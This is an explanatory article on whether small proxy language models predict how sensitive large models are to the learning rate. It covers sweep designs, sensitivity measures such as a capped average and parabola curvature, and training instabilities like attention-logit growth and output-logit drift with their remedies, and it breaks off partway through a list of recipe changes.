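# Do small proxy models show how sensitive large models are to the learning rate?

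## Why large models are tuned on small ones

The learning rate sets how far a neural network's parameters move at each step of training. Developers of a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, have to choose it before training starts, along with a few other settings called hyperparameters. A poor choice wastes part of the training, and a bad enough one ruins it. Hardly anyone can afford to train the large model several times to compare values, so developers compare them on small models, called proxy models, and use the best one to train the large model, called the target.

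The same small runs also measure how much a wrong learning rate hurts performance. Researchers disagree about whether that measurement holds for the large model.

### What happens in a training run

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which start out random. In each training step, the program measures how badly the model predicted a batch of text. It then computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each parameter would have improved the prediction, and moves each parameter a little in that direction. Training repeats this step many times.

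The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss that is 0.06 higher means that the model assigned the correct token about 6 percent less probability on (geometric) average.

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the model of that name, describes a main training phase of 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 GPUs. At 134 million tokens per batch, that is about 224,000 steps.

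The learning rate multiplies each of those small moves. If it is too low, the loss falls slowly and the run ends before the model has learned what it could. If it is too high, the moves overshoot and the loss may rise sharply and never recover, which engineers call divergence. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that trains open models, shows both problems in a sweep, a set of runs that differ only in the setting under test. The team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens at four learning rates. The run at 0.05 diverged almost at once, while the run at 0.0001 was stable but slow. The two values in between, 0.0005 and 0.005, gave comparable results even though one is ten times the other.

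Engineers rarely hold the learning rate constant through a run. They usually start near zero and raise it over a warm-up period, because large updates are risky while the parameters are still random, and later they lower it again (decay) so that the loss can settle. Microsoft AI raised the rate linearly over roughly the first 12 billion tokens, about 90 steps, to a peak of 0.0002, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. Researchers who quote a single learning rate for a run normally mean the peak. A cosine schedule has to end where training ends, so anyone who wants results for two lengths of training has to train twice, which increases the compute needed for sweeps.

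The best learning rate depends on the batch size, because a bigger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the right direction, which makes a bigger step safe. Hugging Face offers the rule of thumb that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

The rule that turns gradients into moves is the optimizer, and the usual one for language models is AdamW. For each parameter it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The result, Δ, is seldom much larger than 1 whatever the scale of the raw gradients, so the learning rate is roughly the longest distance that a parameter travels in one step. AdamW also applies weight decay, a steady pull of every parameter toward zero. In the common software libraries the whole update is

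θ ← θ − η(Δ + λθ)

where θ is the parameter, η the learning rate at that step and λ the strength of the weight decay. Since η multiplies both terms, changing the learning rate in this version also changes how hard the decay pulls. Some researchers separate the two, so that a learning-rate sweep changes only the learning rate.

### Token budgets and convergence

Developers also choose a token budget, which is the number of tokens that a training run processes. Dividing it by the number of parameters gives the tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations.

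In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. Developers now often go far beyond that, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less computing to run. Microsoft's model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them on any one token. It trained on 30 trillion tokens, or about 860 for each of those 35 billion parameters.

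During training, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, toward a floor that depends on the model's size. A model has trained to convergence once further training barely lowers its loss. Convergence is a matter of degree, and it depends much more on tokens per parameter than on tokens alone. Training on 20 billion tokens gives a model with 1 billion parameters a modest 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 10 million parameters gets 2,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss will be close to its floor well before training ends.

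### The price of a full-size sweep

Finding a large target model's best learning rate by training it at several rates would be very expensive. As of November 2026, *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the computing used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the cost of training was growing 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that the group put the cost at $490 million. At that price, a modest sweep of seven learning rates would cost about $3.4 billion. The Grok 4 estimates are uncertain because they rest largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

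Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, some of them at smaller scale.

Small developers also have too little machine time to compare learning rates in full training runs. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, Hugging Face had 384 GPUs for roughly a month, enough for one run of 11 trillion tokens. Comparing four learning rates at full length would have taken the same machines about four months.

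A sweep on small models takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a large one. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) did 642 training runs on models with 5 million to 221 million parameters, varying the learning rate, the batch size and one AdamW setting. The whole sweep took 2.04 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/2,500,000 of the estimate for Grok 4.

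So developers sweep the learning rate on proxy models, which may be smaller than the target model, trained for less time, or both. For example, *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) trains small proxies on short token budgets to estimate the learning rate for a much larger model. The best value on the proxy need not be the best on the target, however, and developers have two main ways to account for the difference.

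One way to choose a large model's learning rate is to find the best rate at several small sizes, fit a formula to those values and extend it to the large model's size. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) cautions that such a formula may not hold outside the range it was fitted on, and that finding a robust one takes a lot of compute.

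The other approach is to change the initial values, multipliers and per-layer learning rates as a model grows, following rules that keep the best learning rate the same. Such a set of rules is called a parameterization. The best known is the maximal update parameterization, or µP, which is designed to do this as the layers get wider, so that a developer can use the proxy's value on the target unchanged.

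### Three things a proxy might reproduce

Both methods concern where the best learning rate lies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, likewise describes the open problem as how to transfer the optimal values reliably from small proxies to large targets. But a sweep produces a whole curve of final loss against learning rate. The curve is usually a valley, and it has at least three features that a developer might want to know about the target.

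A plot of loss against learning rate forms a valley whose lowest point marks the optimal learning rate. The steepness of the valley's sides shows how much the loss rises when the learning rate misses that optimum by a given factor, which researchers call the learning-rate sensitivity. Above a rate called the stability limit, training diverges or settles at a much worse loss. Kalra and Barkeshli note that the loss typically rises gently below the optimum and sharply above it.

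Nothing guarantees that these features carry over together. The numbers below are invented, but nothing about them is far-fetched.

| Learning rate | Proxy's final loss | Target's final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 3.53 | 2.57 |
| 0.0005 | 3.51 | 2.52 |
| 0.001 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.002 | 3.51 | 2.56 |
| 0.004 | 3.53 | diverges |
| 0.008 | 3.58 | diverges |
| 0.016 | diverges | diverges |

The optimal learning rate is 0.001 in both columns, so this proxy predicts the target's optimum exactly. But it greatly underestimates how much the target's loss rises away from that optimum. Doubling the learning rate from the optimum adds 0.01 to the proxy's loss and 0.06 to the target's. The proxy also overestimates the target's stability, since the proxy still trains at 0.008 and the target already fails at 0.004.

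A developer who saw only the proxy's column would think that any learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.004 is nearly as good as the best one, but the top of that range would ruin the large run. The proxy's best rate is also harder to find because its loss varies so little across this range. Runs that differ only in their random starting values end at slightly different losses, and a chance difference of 0.02 would be enough to make 0.002 look like the proxy's best rate. Using that rate on the target would raise its loss by 0.06.

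The proxy could also be more sensitive to the learning rate than the target model. The developer would then use compute on a finer search than necessary.

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, remark that in practice lower sensitivity is not important if the optimal learning rate does not change. That is true for a developer who knows the optimum exactly. Kalra and Barkeshli reply, in effect, that nobody does. A rate taken from a small sweep always has some error, if only because the sweep tested a finite number of values, so it matters whether the penalty for a given error grows or shrinks with scale. Their point seems the stronger one for anybody about to pay for a large run.

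Developers consider more than which learning rate performs best. When Hugging Face chose the rate for SmolLM3 using shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002. The team still chose 0.0002 because the higher rate carried a greater risk of instability over a long run.

### How many tokens each model gets

Measuring how sensitivity to the learning rate changes with model size requires training models of several sizes and choosing how long to train each one. There are two common ways to choose.

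In a fixed-budget design, every model trains on the same number of tokens. *What's in a Tree?* (2026), a study of simple statistical models as stand-ins for real language, uses this design. It trains every proxy and target on 529.2 million tokens, so a proxy trained on real text differs from its target only in width, which isolates the effect of width.

A proportional-budget design trains every model on the same number of tokens per parameter. Microsoft AI uses this design to compare architectures and data on its "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size. In most of its architecture tests, every model on the ladder gets the same ratio, between 100 and 200 tokens per active parameter, though the final model trains at a much higher ratio.

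A comparison across model sizes can fix either the total number of training tokens or the number of tokens per parameter, but not both. If models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters all train on 20 billion tokens, they get 2,000, 200 and 20 tokens per parameter, and the smallest ends far closer to convergence than the largest. If they all get 20 tokens per parameter instead, they train on 200 million, 2 billion and 20 billion tokens. All three then stop at a roughly comparable stage, but the largest has trained on a hundred times as much text as the smallest and, at equal batch size, has taken a hundred times as many steps.

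The designs also differ in how much compute they require. Training the smallest model takes a hundredth of the compute of training the largest if both use the same number of tokens, and a ten-thousandth if the number of tokens is proportional to model size.

The number of tokens each model is trained on appears to affect whether sensitivity to the learning rate grows or shrinks with model size. Wortsman and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens and found that sensitivity grows with size. Porian and colleagues, who included Wortsman, used 20 tokens per parameter and found that it shrinks. They conjectured that the small models in the earlier study seemed robust because they had trained on enough tokens for their size to converge at a wide range of learning rates. If they are right, a small proxy's loss may vary little with the learning rate because the proxy was trained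 for a long time, and this may have little to do with how the large model will behave.

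## How sensitivity to the learning rate is measured

The two studies that disagree measured sensitivity differently. Wortsman and colleagues reduced each curve of loss against learning rate to a single number and compared that number across model sizes. Porian and colleagues plotted the losses from their whole sweep and judged sensitivity from the plots. Researchers have since used other measures, and two of these measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

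### A capped average over a wide range

Wortsman and colleagues train a model at several learning rates and record the final validation loss, which is the loss on text held out from training. Their measure is

S = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

where ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ* is the lowest final loss in the range, and ℓ₀ is the model's loss before any training. Their usual grid has seven rates: 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. A model that reached the same loss at all seven would score zero.

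The minimum in the formula handles diverged runs. A diverged run can end at an enormous loss, or at no finite number at all, and one such run would make a plain average useless. The minimum caps its loss at ℓ₀, the loss of an untrained model. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can produce, so ℓ₀ is about the natural logarithm of the vocabulary's size. The vocabulary in this study has 32,101 tokens, which gives ℓ₀ ≈ ln 32,101 ≈ 10.38.

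That is far above the loss of any successful run. If the best run ends at 3.0, one diverged run among the seven adds (10.38 − 3.0)/7 ≈ 1.05 to S. Losses near the optimum differ by about 0.01 to 0.1, and an excess of 0.1 at one grid point adds only 0.014, so once any run diverges, S depends mostly on how many runs diverged.

The invented numbers below show what this can do. The smaller model's best loss is 3.6 and the larger model's is 3.0.

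| Learning rate | Smaller model's excess loss | Larger model's excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | diverges (7.38 after the cap) |
| Average (S) | 0.17 | 1.11 |

By the capped average, the larger model is more than six times as sensitive as the smaller one, but near the optimum, the same error in the learning rate raises the larger model's loss half as much. The two results differ because the average combines two of the features that a proxy might reproduce, how steeply loss rises around the optimum and the stability limit, and mostly reflects the stability limit.

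Wortsman and colleagues were looking for training instabilities, and the capped average suits that purpose. It is less informative for a developer who is confident of choosing a learning rate within a factor of two or three of the best one and wants to know how much the error will raise the loss. Their finding that sensitivity grows with model size could therefore, in principle, hold even if the loss curve gets flatter near the best learning rate.

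### The loss profile and its curvature

*Time Transfer* (Filatov, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) keeps the whole curve instead of averaging it. It plots the excess loss, ℓ(η) − ℓ(η*), against the ratio η/η*, where η* is the best learning rate. Every curve then reaches zero at a ratio of 1, even if the optima are far apart, and the plot shows how much the loss rises when the rate is doubled or halved. The paper uses these profiles to follow models as the token budget grows. A diverged run affects only its own point on the curve. The drawback is that profiles, unlike single numbers, may not rank two models. The profiles can cross, with one model more sensitive to rates that are too high and the other to rates that are too low.

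Kalra and Barkeshli summarize the bottom of the valley by fitting a parabola. With ν = log₂ η, they write

L(ν) = L* + ½H(ν − ν*)²

where L* is the lowest loss, ν* is its position and H is the curvature. Adding 1 to ν doubles the learning rate, so a rate that is off by a factor of two costs H/2, and one that is off by a factor of four costs 2H.

Using the logarithm of the learning rate makes the lopsided valley more symmetric. It also makes curvatures comparable between models with different optimal learning rates, since multiplying every learning rate by a constant only shifts the curve sideways. Without the logarithm, the same valley centered on a rate ten times lower would have a hundred times the curvature.

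Three runs are enough for a rough estimate. If they are one doubling apart, H is the sum of the two outer losses minus twice the middle one. Porian and colleagues provide real numbers from a model with 901 million parameters, which they trained on about 14 billion tokens to check their predicted settings. At the predicted batch size, the losses were:

| Learning rate | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 2.962 |
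| 0.0012 | 2.947 |
| 0.0024 | 2.943 |
| 0.0048 | 2.964 |
| 0.0096 | 2.991 |

A parabola fitted to the middle three runs has a curvature of 0.025 and an optimum near 0.0019. Fitting all five runs gives a curvature of 0.016 and an optimum near 0.0017. The optimum hardly changes, but the curvature falls by more than a third, so a reported curvature means little without the range of learning rates used in the fit.

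A sweep also yields the slope of the curve between neighboring rates. In *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves*, Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2026) derive two formulas that estimate this slope from training at a single learning rate. In their experiments, the estimates agreed well with the differences between neighboring runs. The slope is zero at the optimum, so it cannot replace the curvature as a measure of sensitivity there. However, one of the formulas can divide the slope among a network's layers. In a GPT-style model, the embedding layer, which converts tokens to vectors, and the output layer, which converts vectors to token probabilities, were especially sensitive.

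### How far the parabola holds

Almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close enough to its minimum. The curvature is useful only if the curve stays close to a parabola over the range of learning-rate errors that developers make.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025) found in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* that the region around the optimum where the loss surface is simple extends quite far. They trained 1,024 models with randomly chosen settings on each of three tasks: pretraining a language model with 33 million parameters, adapting an existing language model to a classification task, and training an image classifier. For the pretraining task they varied six settings, including the learning rate, which they drew from 0.00001 to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale.

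The test was indirect. If the loss is quadratic in d settings, the combinations whose loss is within ε of the best fill an ellipsoid. Its width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The share of random runs whose loss is within ε of the best should therefore grow as ε^(d/2), with some noise from random variation between runs. This prediction fitted the best 44 percent of runs in language-model pretraining, 57 percent in the classification task and 34 percent in image training.

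Lourie and colleagues also measured random variation by retraining the image classifier 128 times at each of eight settings, ranging from bad to good. The results followed a normal distribution for all but the worst setting. The spread was about the same for the six best settings and larger for the two worst.

The quadratic form also fitted an image network that had clearly not finished learning, since it reached only 74.9 percent accuracy against a published 82.1 percent. This is helpful because small proxies and large targets often stop at different distances from convergence, and we could not compare them using a measure that worked only for converged models.

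The evidence is good but incomplete. The 44 percent figure is a share of random combinations of six settings, not of the learning-rate range, and it comes from one small language model. The parabola must also stop fitting before the learning rate reaches the stability limit. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that found fractal-like structure at the boundary between successful and failed training.

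Some researchers test only learning rates well inside that boundary. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) fits a quadratic in log η to eight rates between 0.004 and 0.018, only a 4.5-fold range. This is a sensible way to locate an optimum, but it doesn't show what happens at ten times the best rate.

If the surface is quadratic in several settings, the measured curvature also depends on whether the researcher retunes the other settings at each learning rate or holds them fixed. A different batch size can partly make up for a poor learning rate, so retuning the batch size at every learning rate gives a flatter curve than holding it fixed, for the same model and token budget.

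### What can distort a comparison

The range of learning rates matters most for the capped average. Dropping the rate of 0.3 from the invented example changes the scores from 0.17 and 1.11 to 0.12 and 0.07, which reverses the ranking. No range is obviously correct. For the large runs described earlier, Hugging Face and Microsoft AI both chose a peak rate of 0.0002, which is below the lowest rate on Wortsman and colleagues' usual grid.

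A shift in the optimum can have the same effect as a change of range. Suppose the smaller model's whole curve moves one grid step to the left without changing shape, which brings onto the grid a point where training diverges. The model's score then rises from 0.17 to 1.12. Shifts of this size occur in practice. The learning rates that Porian and colleagues prescribe fall from 0.013 for their smallest model to 0.0024 for their largest, about one and a half steps on that grid.

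Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix and recommend moving the range with the optimum. When they tested the common form of weight decay, they calculated the score over two ranges, 0.0001 to 0.1 and 0.0003 to 0.3, and reported the lower score. They kept the range fixed in their main experiments, saying the models were not large enough to need a shift. Loss profiles and curvatures avoid the problem as long as the sweep extends well past the optimum on both sides.

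The appendix also warns against comparing methods that change what the learning rate means. It gives the example of an optimizer that takes the square root of the learning rate before using it. A thousandfold range of nominal rates would then be only a 32-fold range of actual rates, so any model would look more robust. For this reason, the paper does not report the measure for a method that scales each update by the size of the parameters. It does report the measure for µP, which multiplies a layer's learning rate by a constant and so leaves the ratios between rates unchanged.

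For some other changes, such as a longer warm-up, they could check directly whether the learning rate still meant the same thing. The curves with and without the change coincided up to some critical rate, which suggests that it did.

Finally, they warn that the capped average does not measure how good the model is. A model that learned nothing at any learning rate would score zero, the best possible score, so they advise readers always to look at the curves as well.

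Noise is a bigger problem for the curvature, which depends on small differences. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) estimates that identical runs differ by about 0.1 percent in final loss, or 0.003 at a loss of 3. Porian and colleagues trained some of their smaller models with seven random seeds each. For their main dataset, they used a standard deviation of 0.002 for losses below 3, rising to 0.05 for losses above 7. For a second dataset, OpenWebText2, they used 0.01 at a loss of 3.

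With independent errors of 0.002 per run, the three-run curvature of 0.025 has a standard error of about 0.005. With errors of 0.01, the standard error is 0.024, about as large as the curvature itself, so the estimate is unusable without more runs or repeated seeds. Curvature is harder to estimate for small models because their losses are higher and so tend to be noisier.

Noise also moves the apparent optimum. Filatov and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could change the best rate by a factor of two, which shifts the whole profile sideways. The lowest of several noisy losses is usually low partly by chance, so measuring from it makes every other rate look slightly worse than it is.

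Finally, measured sensitivity depends on the learning-rate schedule. Filatov and colleagues mostly held the learning rate constant after warm-up. Adding a decay phase seemed to raise sensitivity a little, and warm-up lowered it. Studies with different schedules can therefore report different sensitivities for otherwise identical models.

### From excess loss to wasted compute

An excess loss of 0.02 represents more wasted compute in a large model than in a small one, because the same reduction in loss takes more compute when the model is already better.

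A scaling law, which predicts the loss from the compute spent on training, allows a rough conversion. For well-tuned models that divide their compute sensibly between parameters and tokens, the loss approximately follows

L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

where C is the compute, and A and γ are constants. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) calls the constant E the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove, and the remainder, R = L − E, the reducible loss.

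Suppose a badly tuned run spends C and ends ε above the loss that the law predicts. A well-tuned run would have reached that same loss with a smaller amount of compute, C′. Its reducible loss would be R + ε, so A·C′^(−γ) = R + ε, while A·C^(−γ) = R. Dividing one by the other gives

C/C′ = (1 + ε/R)^(1/γ)

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio, called a compute multiplier, to compare architectures.

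Porian and colleagues found a γ of about 0.1, while *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives about 0.154. For illustration, the table applies the formula to an excess of 0.02 and assumes an irreducible loss of 1.8.

| Best loss | Reducible loss | Extra compute if γ = 0.15 | Extra compute if γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.7 | 8% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 0.7 | 21% | 33% |
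| 2.1 | 0.3 | 54% | 91% |

The percentages show how much more compute the badly tuned run used than a well-tuned run would have needed to reach the same loss. A given percentage also represents more compute at a lower loss, since under this law with γ = 0.15, reaching a loss of 2.5 takes about 370 times as much compute as reaching 3.5.

The share of compute wasted therefore depends on the ratio of the excess loss to the reducible loss. If the curvature halves as a model grows but the reducible loss falls to a third, a given error in the learning rate wastes a larger share of the compute than before, even though the curve of excess loss is flatter. Kalra and Barkeshli also divide by the reducible loss when they calculate how robust a transferred learning rate is.

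The extra loss also depends on how far the proxy's learning rate is from the target's optimum. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026), a theoretical study, distinguishes the distance between the two optima from the extra loss that results from training the target at the proxy's rate. On a parabola with curvature H, the extra loss is ½H times the square of the distance in doublings. Porian and colleagues' three middle runs give a curvature of 0.025, so a miss of one doubling adds about 0.0125 to the loss. At their model's loss of 2.943, and the same assumed irreducible loss of 1.8, that is equivalent to 8 to 11 percent more compute. A miss of two doublings adds four times as much loss.

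These conversions require an accurate scaling law. The irreducible loss is hard to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it when the reducible loss is small. The law also has to come from well-tuned models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that a law without hyperparameters describes the best loss attainable for a given number of parameters and amount of data. Porian and colleagues found that their fitted law extrapolated well only for the experiment where they had tuned the settings for each model size.

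For a small model trained on a great many tokens, the formula's floor should instead be the limit set by the model's size, so the reducible loss is the model's distance from that limit. Suppose, again for illustration, that this distance shrinks as the number of tokens to the power −0.3, and that a well-tuned model ends 0.03 above the limit while a poor learning rate adds another 0.03. The well-tuned model would have matched the poorly tuned one with about a tenth of the tokens. The poor learning rate therefore wastes about nine-tenths of the training, although an excess of 0.03 looks like robustness to the learning rate on a plot of final loss.

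## Sweeps that give every model the same number of tokens

Teams that train large language models have often reported runs that became unstable even though smaller models had trained smoothly with the same settings. Few researchers can afford to repeat such a run to find the cause. Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that they could often reproduce the instability in a small model by raising its learning rate. Their sweeps covered models from a few million to more than a billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens.

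### One recipe for every size

The models were Transformers similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, and the larger ones were wider and deeper. They trained on C4, a large collection of web text. Each batch held 256 sequences of 512 tokens and each run took 100,000 steps, so every model trained on about 13.1 billion tokens. The learning rate rose for the first 5,000 steps and then followed a cosine curve down to 0.00001. The optimizer was AdamW, with a weight decay that did not depend on the learning rate.

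The team trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and summarized the results with the capped average described earlier. By default the models had two safeguards, qk-layernorm and z-loss, which other teams had introduced for large models. Removing one safeguard at a time exposed the instability it prevents.

### Attention logits that grow too large

A Transformer's attention layers let each token draw on the tokens before it. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The head scores how much token i should draw on token j as

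z = (q · k)/√d

where q is the query of token i, k is the key of token j and d is the number of entries in each vector. These scores are the attention logits. The softmax function exponentiates them and divides by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights.

At high learning rates, the attention logits can become very large. A token whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. Once the logits reach the thousands, each token draws on a single other token, so the head no longer blends information. Google researchers had seen this failure in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in two language models, one about a thousand times larger than the other.

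They found that the logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. They hypothesized that attention fails before other parts of the network because its logits depend quadratically on the weights. Doubling all the weights doubles the output of an ordinary layer but quadruples the product of a query and a key. The softmax does not seem to cause the growth, since the logits still grew when the team replaced it with another function.

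Qk-layernorm rescales each query and key to a standard size and applies a learned factor before multiplying them. Without that factor, each vector would have length √d and no logit could exceed √d, which is 8 for vectors with 64 entries. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates without qk-layernorm, but a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully with it at a learning rate of 0.3.

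Later work supports this solution, which many researchers call QK norm. In 2025 the open lab Marin scaled up a recipe that had worked well at 8 billion parameters to 32 billion. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), persistent loss spikes appeared around step 70,000, and Marin reports that QK norm fixed them. The instability was not exactly the same as in the small models, where Wortsman's team studied slow divergence rather than sudden spikes.

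QK norm raises the stability limit but does not remove it. In *SimpleGPT* (2026), a model with a billion parameters had trouble converging at a learning rate of 0.002 without QK norm. With it, training was stable at 0.02 and unstable at 0.2. In *Screening Is Enough* (2026), a Transformer with 45 million parameters still diverged at a learning rate of 1 with QK norm alone, but adding a second normalization prevented this.

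Wortsman's team also got slightly better results by normalizing each head separately than by normalizing all the heads of a layer together. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a stronger effect with Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. When all the heads of a layer were normalized together, a few came to dominate and their logits kept growing, probably because a limit on the layer's total still lets one head grow at the expense of the others. Normalizing each head separately stopped this.

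Another way to control the logits is QK-clipping, which shrinks the query and key weights when the logits pass a threshold. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, used it, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026). In the experiments of *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), clipping failed at the highest learning rate, 0.03. Either QK norm or a controlled learning rate for the query and key weights seemed enough to limit the largest logit.

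### Predicting that a larger model would fail

Wortsman and colleagues also used the attention logits to predict a failure. They recorded the largest logit in each model's first layer after 2,000 steps, and every run with a value above 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the largest logit as a function of model size.

At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that the largest logit would pass 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. The team trained that model without qk-layernorm, and it diverged with a largest logit close to the predicted value. This is only one prediction, but the team made it before the run, for a model four times as large as the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

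The threshold of 10,000 came from watching runs fail, so it doesn't establish whether such large logits cause the failure. As a partial check, the team forced the largest logit of a model with 10 million parameters to chosen values. The loss got worse at around 1,000. At 10,000, it was higher than the loss of a model with no attention layers, which could predict each token only from the one before it.

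### Output logits that drift together

The other instability arises in the last layer, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score, y. The softmax turns these output logits into probabilities:

p = e^y / Z

where Z is the sum of e^y over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies both e^y and Z by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. The ordinary loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does nothing to stop all the logits from drifting up or down together.

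Wortsman and colleagues saw this drift in a model with 2.4 million parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.1. Its output logits became very negative and its loss rose toward the end of training, much later than in the attention failure. Without weight decay, the instability appeared at every model size.

The remedy, z-loss, adds a penalty of 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss. This pulls log Z toward zero, where each logit equals the logarithm of its token's probability. If the logits drift until log Z reaches −100, the penalty is 1, which is large next to a typical loss of about 3. Z-loss prevented the divergence in these experiments, and weight decay also helped in the larger models.

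A drift in the logits that would leave the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic can still cause trouble through rounding. Most language models train partly in bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that neighboring values above 128 are at least 1 apart. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives an example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. The highest-scoring token should have a probability of 0.142, but if its logit rounds to 128, its probability falls to 0.091.

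*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation directly by training models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.1, changing only the numerical precision of the last layer. The runs with the lowest precision failed first, those with the usual mixed precision failed later, and those with full 32-bit precision stayed stable with all five random seeds. Z-loss also prevented the failure in mixed precision with all five seeds.

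They also explain how AdamW starts the drift. For each training example, the predicted probabilities and the target values each sum to 1, so the last layer's gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary. Updates proportional to these gradients would not move the average output vector. But AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, which differs between common and rare tokens, so the updates no longer cancel and the average moves a little at each step.

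The drift adds up over time, so this instability gets worse with longer training. Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, or about 240 tokens per parameter. In one run at a high learning rate, the loss looked healthy for most of training, then began to climb and never recovered. Training a small model for a long time can therefore expose a stability limit that would not appear in a shorter run, so long training does not always make a model look more robust.

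Z-loss was also less reliable than it first appeared. Stollenwerk's team closely followed the original design, with the same seven learning rates and 13.1 billion tokens for every model, but used different data and made a few changes to the architecture. Some of their runs with z-loss still diverged at high learning rates, and they point out that the original study's plots show similar behavior.

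### Sensitivity rises with size

The safeguards made models much less sensitive to the learning rate, but Wortsman and colleagues found that sensitivity increased with the number of parameters both with and without qk-layernorm.

The near-replication shows the same trend in models that had no serious instabilities. Stollenwerk's team compared z-loss with two other remedies: soft-capping, which limits the output logits to a fixed range, and centering, which subtracts the average output vector after every step. The table gives the capped average for each remedy. I calculated the tokens per parameter from the common token budget.

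| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Z-loss | Soft-capping | Centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 820 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| 29 million | 450 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| 57 million | 230 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| 109 million | 120 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 221 million | 59 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.061 |

With soft-capping or centering, sensitivity roughly doubles as the model grows 14-fold. The z-loss column is more erratic because a single diverged run can dominate the average. Stollenwerk and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, since chance affects which runs diverge.

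Making models deeper raised their sensitivity to the learning rate faster than making them wider in the original study, which varied depth at a width of 512 and width at six layers. At the largest size tested, however, the deeper model reached a lower loss than the wider one. Scaling both together gave the lowest loss.

*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports a more extreme test of depth, using models only 128 wide with 48 to 512 layers. The researchers trained every model on about 2.6 billion tokens and swept the learning rate at every depth. Post-Norm, a common design that normalizes the signal after each block of the network, trained successfully with up to 256 layers at its best learning rate. With 512 layers, it diverged at every rate they tried.

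Wortsman and colleagues also tested several changes to the training recipe:

- **Warm-up:** A longer warm-up lowered sensitivity, most clearly in the larger models. Those models were unstable at a learning rate of 0.3 unless the warm-up was long.
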